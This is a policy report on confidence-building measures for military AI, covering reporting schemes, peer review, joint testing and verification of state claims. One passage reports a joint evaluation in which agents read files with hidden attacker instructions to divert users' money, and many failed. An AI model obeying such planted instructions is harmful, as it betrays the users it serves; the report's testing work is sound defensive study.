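Submitted returns can also damage trust. A form may contradict press reports, or a state may declare no major changes while its biotechnology industry is growing fast. The cause may be innocent, such as a rushed official or two agencies that did not consult each other, but readers cannot know that. Critics have also complained that the forms' questions are falling behind the science. AI changes faster than most of biology, so a form written as if "the system" stayed the same would be out of date within a year or two.

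The UN arms register shows that a scheme can start well and then fade. States created it after the 1991 Gulf War, when they learned how many weapons Iraq had been able to buy. One feature worth copying is that the exporter and importer report the same deal separately, so a reader who sees 20 tanks in one return and 12 in the other knows that something is wrong. In the register's best years, many returns came from states reporting that they had bought and sold nothing. These "nil" returns take minutes to write, and they let readers distinguish a state with nothing to declare from one that ignored the request.

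The reasons so many states then stopped reporting are less clear. They faced no penalty for missing a return, and some exporting and importing states now also have to report under the Arms Trade Treaty. Ministries that were never asked about their figures may also have concluded that nobody was reading them.

Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment like the AI declarations, states announce rocket launches in advance. Austria serves as the contact office and passes the notices on, while the chair rotates every year. This works fairly well because a launch is easy to define and hard to hide. Satellites would detect the rocket anyway, so the notice reveals little, and it reduces the risk that someone mistakes a test for an attack. A software update is neither easy to define nor hard to hide, and satellites can't detect it, so a notice would reveal more. The code also lacks the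 states whose absence matters most, since China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have never joined.

The cyber directory grew quickly, probably because joining it takes almost no effort and reveals only a name and an address. UNODA runs it and sends test messages to see whether the contacts answer. According to Puscas, a UN working group also recommended that the contacts meet regularly and practise using the directory in exercises.

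Without such upkeep, a contact list soon goes out of date, because military postings often last only two or three years. Suppose 47 states each name one officer, a third of the officers move on each year, and nobody updates the list. After two years, about 21 of the 47 names would still be correct (47 × ⅔ × ⅔). A ministry should therefore list an office with a duty roster instead of a person, and whoever runs the list should publish how many contacts answered the last test message.

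### What keeps participation high

Participation in these schemes seems to depend mainly on how much work a report takes, how much it reveals and whether anyone uses it. A contact entry takes little work and reveals little, whereas a biological weapons return needs input from several ministries and discloses information on a sensitive subject.

An organiser can do most about the third. Suppose each of 47 ministries spends 15 working days on its return on military AI, for a total of 705 days, or about three full-time jobs. If one person at a secretariat spends a day reading each return and sending back two or three questions, that adds 47 days. Leaving out this reader would save little time and could make the ministries' work pointless.

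Puscas observes that voluntary schemes create an expectation of compliance over time, and that other governments have reacted sternly when a state abruptly dropped a practice it had followed for decades. A new scheme for AI has no such history to encourage compliance. Its first three or four years will probably decide whether ministries come to see filing a return as routine, so its designers should request less information in the first form than they would like.

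### What states told UNIDIR they would accept

At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR invited delegates from a group of states to a closed workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. The delegates came from all the UN's regional groups, but UNIDIR did not publish the number of states. They scored possible measures from 1 to 4 on political acceptability and on expected impact. The table gives the average scores that Puscas reports for nine of the measures.

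| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices and lessons from AI testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Support training for experts who review the legality of weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
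| Hold exchanges between national experts on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish general information on how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Start a new international mechanism for exchanges on safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

If 20 states answered and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, each average would have a standard error of about 0.16 (0.7 ÷ √20), so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The one-point gap between the second row and the last is much harder to explain by chance.

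The second row is encouraging for anyone planning a test exchange, but it concerns practices and lessons. Nobody asked the delegates whether they would share evaluation results or red-team findings, and they would almost certainly have been less willing to do so. They also scored training other people's legal reviewers slightly higher than describing their own reviews. Puscas suggests that states may be more willing to help build capacity than to share information about their own procedures, which fits the argument for keeping help separate from checking.

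The delegates' lack of enthusiasm for new bodies is partly practical. Small delegations cannot staff another forum, and one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Some delegates, however, gave a new mechanism high marks. All the scores date from before the United States turned against UN work on military AI, and they record what diplomats at a workshop thought feasible, without committing their governments.

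### Choosing a design

Puscas reproduces a test for any confidence-building measure that a UN expert group on outer space proposed in 2013. The test consists of five questions about the measure (who should do what, why, when and how) and the same five questions about confirming that it has been done. The entries below illustrate how the test could apply to a possible yearly report on military AI testing.

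| Question | Carrying out the measure | Confirming it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who? | The ministry's senior AI official signs the return | The secretariat checks that it came from the office on the contact list |
| What? | Four pages on test policy, test methods, changes since last year and lessons learned | Every question has an answer, even if it is "withheld", "not known" or "nothing to report" |
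| Why? | Partners learn how the state tests, and can borrow what works | Partners can see who took part before they rely on the exchange |
| When? | By 31 March | The secretariat publishes a list of returns on 30 April |
| How? | One part for the public, one for members only | A reader compares the return with last year's and sends questions |

The last column confirms only that a return arrived and is complete, not that it is true.

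Publishing the returns would let parliaments, journalists and researchers read them, and some of those readers are more persistent than any foreign ministry. But officials write less when everyone can read it. Splitting the return into a public part and a confidential part would solve most of this problem, provided the secretariat publishes the names of all states that filed. The Biological Weapons Convention has a looser arrangement, in which each state party decides whether to make its own forms public.

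A yearly report suits information that changes slowly, such as policies and test methods, but is too slow for dangerous weaknesses and most evaluation results. Notices tied to specific events would be more current, but they require a clear definition of the event. The release of a new version is unsuitable because developers may issue one every week. First use outside a test range and withdrawal from service for safety reasons are clearer, and they happen rarely enough that a ministry could keep up. Withdrawals may be embarrassing to report, so states would probably send those notices only to close partners at first.

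The main choice for running the exchange is between a rotating host and a permanent secretariat. A rotating host costs the group almost nothing and gives several governments a stake in the exchange's success. But each handover loses files and experience, and a single uninterested host can stop everything for a year. A secretariat keeps its files and experience, sends reminders and answers questions from new officials. It can be small; the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention has only ever had a handful of staff for more than 180 parties. A military AI exchange could copy the Hague Code, with a rotating chair and one state that keeps the files.

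Delegates at UNIDIR's workshop disagreed about membership. Some pointed out that confidence-building measures for cyber security had worked well at the regional level. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for instance, agreed to name contact points and have their experts meet at least three times a year. Others feared that a small group would develop its own understanding of standards and risks, which would be "impossible" to spread to everyone else later.

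The second group's argument is more convincing for standards than for reporting forms. If a few states try out a form for two years and publish the blank version, others can adopt or criticise it before it is fixed. Admitting observers also helps. The 14 governments that observed the 2024 Washington meeting could see what endorsement would involve without committing themselves.

A larger group also needs a rule for making decisions. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make Russia and the United States more willing to engage with a UN process, since either could block an outcome it disliked. But any single member could also block changes to the reporting form. Members could reduce this risk by requiring consensus for new commitments while letting the secretariat update technical definitions on its own.

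### Proposals for a permanent home

Two recent proposals would give such exchanges a more stable base than a rotating host. One is in *Responsible by Design* (2025), by the Global Commission on REAIM, a panel of experts that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. The commission proposes a permanent dialogue between states, companies and civil society, which would start from a yearly REAIM meeting and could later move to an existing secretariat or into the UN. It also proposes a network of experts with a central hub, which would maintain "trusted repositories" of knowledge, watch for new developments and support confidence-building measures.

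The yearly meeting is still an aspiration. The first three REAIM summits were 19 and 17 months apart, and Kenya plans to host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027, 14 months after A Coruña. A summit is also an awkward place to exchange test information because companies and campaigners attend. The expert network is more promising. A repository of blank test plans, glossaries, model contracts and anonymous lessons learned would help states with little testing capacity, but it would become less useful over time if nobody were responsible for removing old material.

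Romansky (2025) makes the other proposal in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European think tanks. She looks to the European Union's AI Act, which mainly covers civilian AI, for ideas that could break the deadlock over military AI. One is to invest in an "information-based oversight body" that would help make the results of international talks relevant and practical. Romansky also coordinated the commission's project and drafted its report, so the two proposals are not independent.

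She argues that civilian rules are a sensible model because armed forces buy much of their AI from the same industry and use the same techniques. That is persuasive for test methods and documentation, but less so for oversight. The authorities that enforce the AI Act can demand documents from a company and fine it if it refuses, while a body for military AI would have only the information that governments chose to send and what it could find in public. It could still usefully list which states had answered which questions, or point out that a ministry's submission omits a system its air force has advertised. Governments would have to agree in advance to tolerate this, and the UNIDIR scores for new mechanisms suggest that many would hesitate.

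States may find an existing institution easier to accept than a new one. UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026, during the Geneva exchanges. Robin Geiss, the institute's director, said it had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, as ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports. The United States gave money even though it had boycotted the exchanges. In October, Geiss announced a forum on military AI within the centre, but was vague about what it would do.

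The centre could host a contact list or a repository without waiting for a General Assembly vote, though states would need to supply the contents. Its funding is insecure because UNIDIR depends on voluntary contributions, which donors can stop at any time. Diplomats' attention is also limited. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that AI was on the agenda of many intergovernmental forums in 2025. In a small foreign ministry, the same two or three people may have to cover all of them. A state that wants a repository would achieve more by lending UNIDIR an engineer for two years and contributing its own test glossary as the first entry than by proposing another meeting.

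## Peer review and joint testing

A yearly return gives other governments only a ministry's own description of its testing. Peer review and joint testing take more effort but involve other states more directly. In a peer review, experts from other states assess one state's practice, using questions all participants have agreed on. In joint testing, several states test the same system or use the same test. Armed forces have already tried joint testing of AI. There seems to be no peer review of military AI yet, so the evidence on how one might work comes from other fields.

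### A peer review, step by step

A review of the fictional army that owns System K could have five steps:

1. The participating states agree on the questions. "Do you test adequately?" invites a simple yes. "Which version did you last test, and which version is in the field?" is harder to answer vaguely.
2. The ministry assesses itself. It answers in writing and attaches its directives and blank test plans. This can help before any foreigner arrives, because the ministry may discover that its last test covered version 2.3 while the artillery already uses version 2.4.
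3. Experts visit. A team of five might include test engineers, a military lawyer and an officer who has used similar systems. Over a week, they follow a few systems from purchase to use and interview the people who tested, approved and operate them.
4. The team sends the ministry a draft. The ministry can correct mistakes, ask the team to remove secrets and add a reply. It should not be able to delete a criticism, so if the two sides still disagree, the report should contain both views.
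5. After a year or two, the ministry reports what it has changed, and one or two of the experts return to look.

The visiting experts should choose the systems in the third step. Suppose the army has 40 AI systems and eight lack an up-to-date test. If the experts pick five at random, they have about a 69% chance of including at least one of the eight, but the chance may be zero if the host picks. A random choice requires a complete list of systems, which some armies will refuse to show, though they might accept sharing a list of code numbers and general types.

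A peer review can expose less than an exchange of test results. To learn whether an army acted on a failed winter test, reviewers need the date of the test and the decision that followed, but not the images or the score. They will still notice things nobody meant to show them, as arms inspectors do, so the host state will want a say in who the reviewers are.

### What bank supervision and nuclear power can teach

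The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Together with its regional partner bodies, it evaluates more than 200 countries and territories. Assessors from other members study a country's laws, then spend about two weeks there interviewing officials and banks. The country comments on drafts before the members debate, adopt and publish the report.

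FATF assessors give each country forty grades for whether it has the laws and powers that the standards require. A second set of eleven grades, added in 2013, covers how well the system works in practice. A military review could make the same distinction for measure I of the Political Declaration. The first grade would depend on whether a directive requires tests before fielding, and the second on whether those tests took place and changed any decisions.

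The United States and China are both FATF members, and both have gone through an evaluation. Rivals can therefore review each other, at least on a subject where a visit reveals little of military value.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators was founded in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Its members review each other's plants about every four years. A team of experienced staff from other plants spends two or three weeks on site, watching people run the control room and carry out maintenance. The report goes to the operator and stays confidential, which makes it easier for staff to speak frankly. A smaller team returns later to see what has improved.

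Both schemes have backing that the AI declarations lack. The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public list, and foreign banks then tend to check payments from that country more closely. In the worst cases, the FATF calls on its members to take countermeasures.

Nuclear operators have a different reason to cooperate, since one company's accident hurts the others. Germany shut its oldest reactors within days of the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors in the country have to contribute, up to a limit. American operators also have their own institute, whose grades affect what a plant pays for insurance.

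| Feature | Where it comes from | Could a military review copy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate grades for rules and practice | FATF | Yes |
| A right to answer the draft | Both | Yes |
| Watching ordinary work | Nuclear operators | Partly, at test ranges and in exercises |
| A confidential report | Nuclear operators | Yes, with a public list of the states that took part |
| Published grades | FATF | Risky, because a state with poor grades can simply leave |
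| Pressure through banks | FATF | No, since endorsing a declaration opens no market that others could close |
| Shared liability | American nuclear operators | Only a weak version, within a military coalition |

The last row suggests beginning with coalition partners. If one partner's targeting software causes a strike on a hospital, the whole coalition takes some of the blame and may lose the host country's permission to operate there. Partners therefore have a reason to care about each other's testing that endorsing states outside a coalition do not.

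Governments occasionally accept a review without such pressure. France invited experts from other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention to a trial peer review in 2013, and Germany opened a military microbiology institute in Munich to foreign visitors in 2016. Few other states followed. The hosts volunteered and chose what to show, so these visits are better evidence that confident states will admit reviewers than that reviews find problems.

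### What civilian laboratories learned by testing together

The best-documented joint tests of AI are civilian ones run by the network of government institutes whose advice on testing language models appears above. At the time of the tests, it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The American and Singaporean results differed even though both teams gave the model the same eight worked examples.

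The three teams then exchanged code and logs. They traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the way their software extracted the final number from the text. Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so the model's apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8% although the model had not changed. If the teams had been armies that exchanged only percentages, Singapore's partners would have believed that the model made almost three times as many mistakes as it did.

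In a reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the model. Scores ranged from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States, whose team had spent extra time refining its instructions and told the model to reason step by step. Both scores are valid, but Britain's is closer to what a casual user would get, and the United States' is closer to what a determined user could achieve.

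Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise dealt with agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two parts and identifies the models only by letters.

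The first part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. In some tasks, an agent had to read a file in which an attacker had hidden an instruction to send the user's money elsewhere. An agent passed if it ignored or refused the instruction. Model A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. Neither model was consistently safer in English across the kinds of task.

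These rates combine unsafe behavior with other failures, such as refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The sample was also small, so a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once.

Scoring was also difficult. Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and human graders disagreed with them in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. The humans sometimes disagreed with each other too, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on ambiguous cases before the test. Armies would need to do the same for questions such as whether a drone that pauses over a possible target has behaved correctly.

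Translation also caused problems. If a name changed in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use, the tool would fail. Two armies that translate a test into their own languages could easily create differences that have nothing to do with their systems.

In the second part, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia had two models attempt 119 hacking exercises. They changed one setting at a time and found that the choice of exercises affected the results most. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and ten attempts per exercise gave hardly more certainty than five. These findings are useful to anyone with a small test budget.

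The network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It met in Seoul in 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance on good practice, and plans further guidance with particular attention to agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarizes a paper in which the Canadian institute favours sharing the aims and methods of tests but withholding dangerous details, such as the data for tests of hacking skills.

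Smaller groups are also testing together. South Korea and Singapore examined whether AI agents leak data during routine customer service and office work, as described in Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, but it remains in the network. Its institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and CAISI (2026) said it would keep advocating for American interests within the network. The United States has so far stayed more engaged in this technical forum, which has no military mandate, than in the diplomatic ones.

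### The AUKUS trials

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone further with military systems through AUKUS, a security partnership whose second part, or "pillar", covers advanced technology. In April 2023, at Upavon airfield in England, they exchanged AI models, which is the fullest form of disclosure, and used them on each other's drones for a reconnaissance mission. They also retrained models while the drones were in the air, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023).

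The second trial took place in South Australia in late 2023. Britain and the United States brought unarmed robotic ground vehicles set up to represent missile launchers and other unmanned vehicles. Australian scientists then attacked them by using electronic warfare, interfering with their optical sensors and disrupting their position and timing signals. An American official called this "rigorous red teaming" in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024).

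This division of roles is worth copying because a red team from another country does not share the owner's assumptions about what an enemy would try. The drawback is that the red team learns how to disable an ally's vehicles, which probably limits the method to very close partners.

In December 2023, the three defence ministers announced that they would bring resilient AI into their national programmes during 2024, according to the UK government. In another trial, AI-enabled drones helped a human operator find and destroy ground targets while the three countries exchanged data. The UK government said this was the first use of this kind of technology under real-time military conditions.

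Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the partners learned. The American account of the vehicle trial describes the attacks but not how many succeeded or what the engineers repaired afterwards. The wider group of endorsing states can copy the format of these trials but has received almost none of the findings.

The three countries already had a long history of testing military technology with Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes a 2018 exercise in Australia in which more than 100 engineers from the five countries tried out software meant to let one operator control 17 unmanned systems.

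### Existing agreements that provide legal cover

In her study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, Stanley-Lockman argues that the Pentagon could do much more with its existing agreements. Two kinds of agreement matter most for joint testing.

International test and evaluation agreements allow a country to use another's test range for a fee, lend equipment, send staff and legally share test data. In August 2021, the United States had bilateral agreements of this kind with eleven countries, nine of them in Europe, and a joint one with its Five Eyes partners. Each user pays for its own tests, so governments do not have to agree on a common budget first. One arrangement can also cover several test periods over several years, which suits software that needs retesting after every update.

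A data exchange annex is narrower, listing exactly which technical information two governments may exchange, including classified research. Governments can attach one to a procurement agreement of the kind the United States had with 26 countries at the time. An American–Israeli annex from 1970 covered software development methods and the testing of new technologies. Two cautious ministries could begin with an annex on methods for testing image recognition and add results for named systems later.

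Like security agreements, these arrangements permit sharing without requiring it. Stanley-Lockman also notes that Australia and New Zealand were the only Indo-Pacific countries with a test and evaluation agreement, so Japan, South Korea and India would have needed a new one or some other route. Because the United States is a party to every agreement in her study, two European armies that want to test without it would need their own arrangement.

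### Which allied bodies were active in 2026

NATO has several bodies that could host joint tests, but some are more active than others. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board brings together members from governments, universities, companies and civil society. At its first meeting in February 2023, the board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, due by the end of that year, according to NATO (2023). NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, still lists the board, but the page's timeline records only the start of work on the standard, not its completion.

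The AI Partnership for Defense is an informal forum that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center created in 2020. By August 2021 it had 16 members, including Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Its members discussed policies and staffing more than technical exchanges. The Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office in 2022.

| Body | What it could contribute | Public signs of activity in 2026 |
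| --- | --- | --- |
| NATO Innovation Ranges | Sites for testing drones, underwater systems, communications and cyber tools | Repeated test campaigns in Latvia |
| Test centres of DIANA, NATO's agency for defence start-ups | Laboratories across the alliance, 182 in March 2024 | NATO describes the agency as active, but there is no clear sign of shared AI tests between governments |
| Data and AI Review Board | A common standard and a place to discuss it | No meeting or publication that is easy to find |
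| AI Partnership for Defense | A forum that includes close partners outside NATO | Apparently none |

The test ranges are the most promising. Six allies agreed to set them up in June 2025, and the Latvian range held its first test campaign from 9 to 13 March 2026, with companies from allied countries and Ukraine, according to NATO (2026). The fifth campaign of the year is due to begin on 7 December. These campaigns mainly test drones and defences against them, and companies bring much of the equipment. A government that wanted to compare its AI tests with an ally's would have to add that purpose to the campaigns.

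Politics could hinder peer review and joint testing. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argues that the United States has dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy and now puts speed first. Practical work has still continued. Latvia opened another test centre, for military AI and communications, with American participation in autumn 2026 (Militarnyi, *Latvia Opens Military AI and 6G Communications Testing Center With U.S. Participation*, 2026).

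### Three designs for a joint test

An official who wants to propose a joint test has three main options. The entries below are inferences from the exercises described above.

| Design | What participants learn | What they expose | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared test, which each state runs at home on its own system | How different systems perform on the same task | Their systems' scores, and some weaknesses | A state trains its system on the test, or repeats the test until the score looks good |
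| A shared test on a neutral, unclassified system | Whether their laboratories get the same answer, and why not | The competence of their testers | Everyone agrees on methods and never moves on to real systems |
| A common test centre | How systems perform in the same realistic conditions, including under attack | The systems' behaviour, to the host and perhaps to other visitors | Participants stay away after a bad result |

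For the first design, the organisers could collect 2,000 images, give 1,000 to all participants for practice and keep the rest sealed until the day of the test. An observer from another ministry could watch the single permitted run. This makes cheating harder, but each participant must trust that whoever keeps the sealed images has not shown them to its own developers.

The 2024 exercise with Llama used the second design. Only this design would suit nearly all endorsing states, because no state has to bring a military system. Each army's testers could score the same commercial program, such as one that recognises vehicles in public photographs. The scores would not measure System K's performance, but they would make later results easier to interpret. Suppose Army A reports 95% for its own system and Army B reports 91% for its own. If B's laboratory had earlier scored the commercial program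 four points lower than A's did, the two armies' systems may be equally good.

The Latvian range shows how the third design can fail. In the first round of tests there, more than 90% of the electronic warfare products failed against drones heavily modified for the battlefield. The UK Defence Journal reported that several companies then declined to join the second round because they feared for their reputations. Kairišs, who presented the work of the Latvian centre that hosts the range, said the companies had misunderstood its purpose, which was to help them improve.

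The companies' fear was reasonable, since the same centre also buys drones for Latvia. NATO announced a marketplace for "NATO-tested" counter-drone systems in July 2026. If the marketplace lists products based on their results at the ranges, companies will have even more reason to bring only what they expect to pass. A ministry with an export industry may do the same. A common centre should therefore separate trials meant for improvement from those that lead to a certificate or a contract, and give the results of the improvement trials only to the system's owner.

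States could sensibly start with the neutral system, then run a shared test at home among allies, and take real systems to a common centre only with partners that already have a test agreement. The first step takes little staff time. In the 2024 exercise, technical experts from the three institutes met once a week for about two months.

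## Checking whether what states report is true

An observer at a joint test can confirm only what happened in that run. Partners must take the reporting ministry's word for nearly everything else in an exchange. If a yearly return says that an army tests every AI system before it enters service, partners cannot tell from the return alone whether the claim is true.

### What each promise would need as proof

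Much of the Political Declaration is too loosely worded to check. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a test was "appropriate and rigorous", but they would more easily agree on whether every system in service has a test report on its current version, signed before that version reached the troops. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats turning policy goals into measurable rules as a separate unsolved problem. The endorsing states could start writing such rules by using their power to agree on additional measures.

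Even when states make precise claims, the evidence for checking them is in different places. The table sorts the declaration's ten measures by where a checker would mainly have to look. This sorting is inferred from the declaration's wording.

| Main source of proof | Measures | What a checker would look for | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | A (adopting the principles), C (senior oversight), F (auditable documentation), H (defined uses) | A directive older than the systems it governs; signed approvals; a complete technical file | Nobody follows the directive, or someone wrote the file afterwards |
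| Tests of the system | D (bias), I (safety and effectiveness), J (safeguards) | Error rates for each kind of object and terrain; a cut-off that works on demand | The army fields a different version |
| Conduct in operations | B (lawful use), E (appropriate care), G (training) | Mission logs, investigations, interviews with operators | Foreigners rarely get to see any of this |

Some measures belong partly in another row. A legal review under measure B is a document, but it does not show whether a later strike was lawful. Course records show that analysts attended a lesson on trusting machines too readily, but checking whether they open the video before accepting an alert requires their shift logs. A ministry can also define a system's use correctly on paper while an artillery unit uses it for something else.

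A state's report can mislead because an entry is false or because the list is incomplete. Baker and colleagues base their framework on this distinction between declared and undeclared activities. They also point out that a state that cheats will choose the method least likely to be discovered, so a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Excellent tests of declared systems are therefore of limited use if an army can leave a system off its list.

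### Why the methods of nuclear arms control do not carry over

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which was hard to tell apart from the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two missiles as externally identical, while Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* mentions only an identical first stage. Inspectors distinguished the missiles without opening them, using a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The readings differed because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one.

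The method worked because the warheads produced the signal, and the Soviet Union could not easily have changed the reading without changing the warheads. Even so, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that nuclear treaties have so far focused on delivery systems such as missiles, which are easier to observe. Checking warheads directly would require more intrusion than nuclear-armed states have been willing to accept.

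An AI model is a file of numbers, so a drone running version 2.3 of System K looks exactly like one running version 2.4. The file doesn't show what the model is used for either, because the same model could count lorries on a relief route or find targets for artillery, depending on how people and other software use its alerts.

The behaviour of an AI model that processes images is hard to check from outside, because it depends on the images the model receives and nobody can try them all. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's inner workings in terms people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, judge that these methods cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept.

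Scher and Thiergart (2024) are somewhat more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They agree that many ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but argue that greater physical access can often replace them. The options below start with those that need the least access.

### Reading documents and auditing test records

Anyone can compare a ministry's publications with other public sources. For example, a directive that took effect in June cannot have governed a system that entered service in March. Budget papers, tender notices and manufacturers' brochures may also mention systems that are missing from the ministry's report. This requires few resources and nobody's permission, but it mostly catches careless mistakes and obvious omissions.

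In an audit of test records, the auditor picks a system, asks for the original record and checks it against records that other offices made at the time. Suppose the ministry reports that System K went through a winter trial from 12 to 16 January. The test range's booking log should show those dates, the fuel and travel claims should match them, and the weather service should have recorded snow. The raw file of the system's answers should also produce the reported score. One official can write a false test report in an afternoon, but making the records of five offices agree with it would require people in those offices to collude.

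A foreign auditor would see many sensitive details in these records, so most states would admit only close allies. A state may more readily accept its own audit office, whose staff have no stake in the weapon programme and may already have security clearances. The office could answer questions that the endorsing states had agreed on, and publish only the answers. The American audit of the Osprey aircraft shows that such an office can publicly criticise its country's armed forces. But some countries' audit offices are much less independent, and a rival would probably not trust any such office.

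### Visits on the pattern of the Vienna Document

The best-known European scheme for checking military reports is the Vienna Document, last updated in 2011. In it, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) promise to exchange data about their land and air forces every year and to admit visitors to check it. Like the AI declarations, the document is politically binding but not a treaty.

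It provides for two kinds of visit, each with a quota:

- In an inspection, up to four inspectors look for unreported military activity in a chosen area for up to 48 hours. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state.
- In an evaluation visit, a small team goes to a particular unit to check the data its government has reported. A state has to accept one such visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to a maximum of 15.

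Hosts can keep inspectors away from sensitive points. Inspection quotas limit the burden on the host, but friendly states can use up the quota before a suspicious neighbour asks for an inspection. The *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on advanced AI with commentary, cites a precedent with much more frequent inspections, the START I nuclear treaty, which led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

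The Vienna Document has worked poorly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022, Ukraine used one of the document's procedures to ask Russia to explain the troops near Ukraine's border, and Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. Russia later stopped sending its yearly data. The scheme could not prevent the war, but Russia's refusal to explain itself was a warning. Under a treaty, such a refusal can itself be a violation, as Baker and colleagues note. Under a political declaration, the other states can do little more than publicise it.

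*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) examines which parts of the document could apply to AI. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, thinks inspection of AI software is unlikely, both because of the usual worry about secrets and because experts are unsure how to test such software conclusively. He also doubts the document will be formally updated soon, so he recommends that states borrow its ideas voluntarily.

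One of these ideas is the demonstration, in which a state that fields a new type of major weapon has to show it to representatives of the other participating states. Miotto suggests extending this to weapons that contain AI. An army could show an armoured vehicle planning its own route and correcting it on the way, without handing over the software or the training data. He argues that neighbours often care more about why a drone is at their border than about whether its software works well.

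A demonstration is weak evidence that a test report is accurate, because the army chooses the vehicle, the route and the weather, and can rehearse. Visitors learn that the vehicle can follow a route on its own, but not how often it fails. They could learn more if they chose one vehicle from a row of twenty and set the destination themselves. They could also ask for the test report on that vehicle's software version.

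The right under the document to ask another state to clarify its defence plans may be more useful. If a state reports that System K only assists analysts, but its army's published doctrine describes the system as firing automatically, another government can ask which is true. The state can still answer falsely, but a named official has to give the answer, and others can quote it later.

### Tests by a trusted third party

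A visit can show that a test took place, but someone has to repeat the test to find out whether the result was right. A laboratory that neither side controls could run its own images through the system and report the outcome, but the owner would again risk exposing secret details about the model.

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement that reduces this risk. The side that wants proof supplies and guards the computers, so it knows that the test runs as agreed. The model's owner guards the building where the test runs and lets only a short answer out. For example, a "pass" or "fail" for each of 12 conditions is 12 bits of information. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), stored at 4 bits each, takes up 32 billion bits, so nobody could smuggle it out in such an answer. An answer of "fail in snow" would still be valuable to an enemy, so the parties also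 have to agree on who may read it.

According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute ran a small civilian pilot of confidential testing with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features built into chips.

*Pathways to Action* warns that AI is changing faster than the methods for testing it. Civilian auditors already face this problem, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* It matters more for planning tools built on the newest language models than for System K, which uses image recognition, because engineers have been testing image recognition for decades.

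The third party can only report on the copy that the army brings to the laboratory. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, observes the same weakness in civilian audits, where no outsider can confirm that the audited system is the one people are using. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where users can check each component against a published fingerprint.

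### Proving that the fielded model is the one that passed

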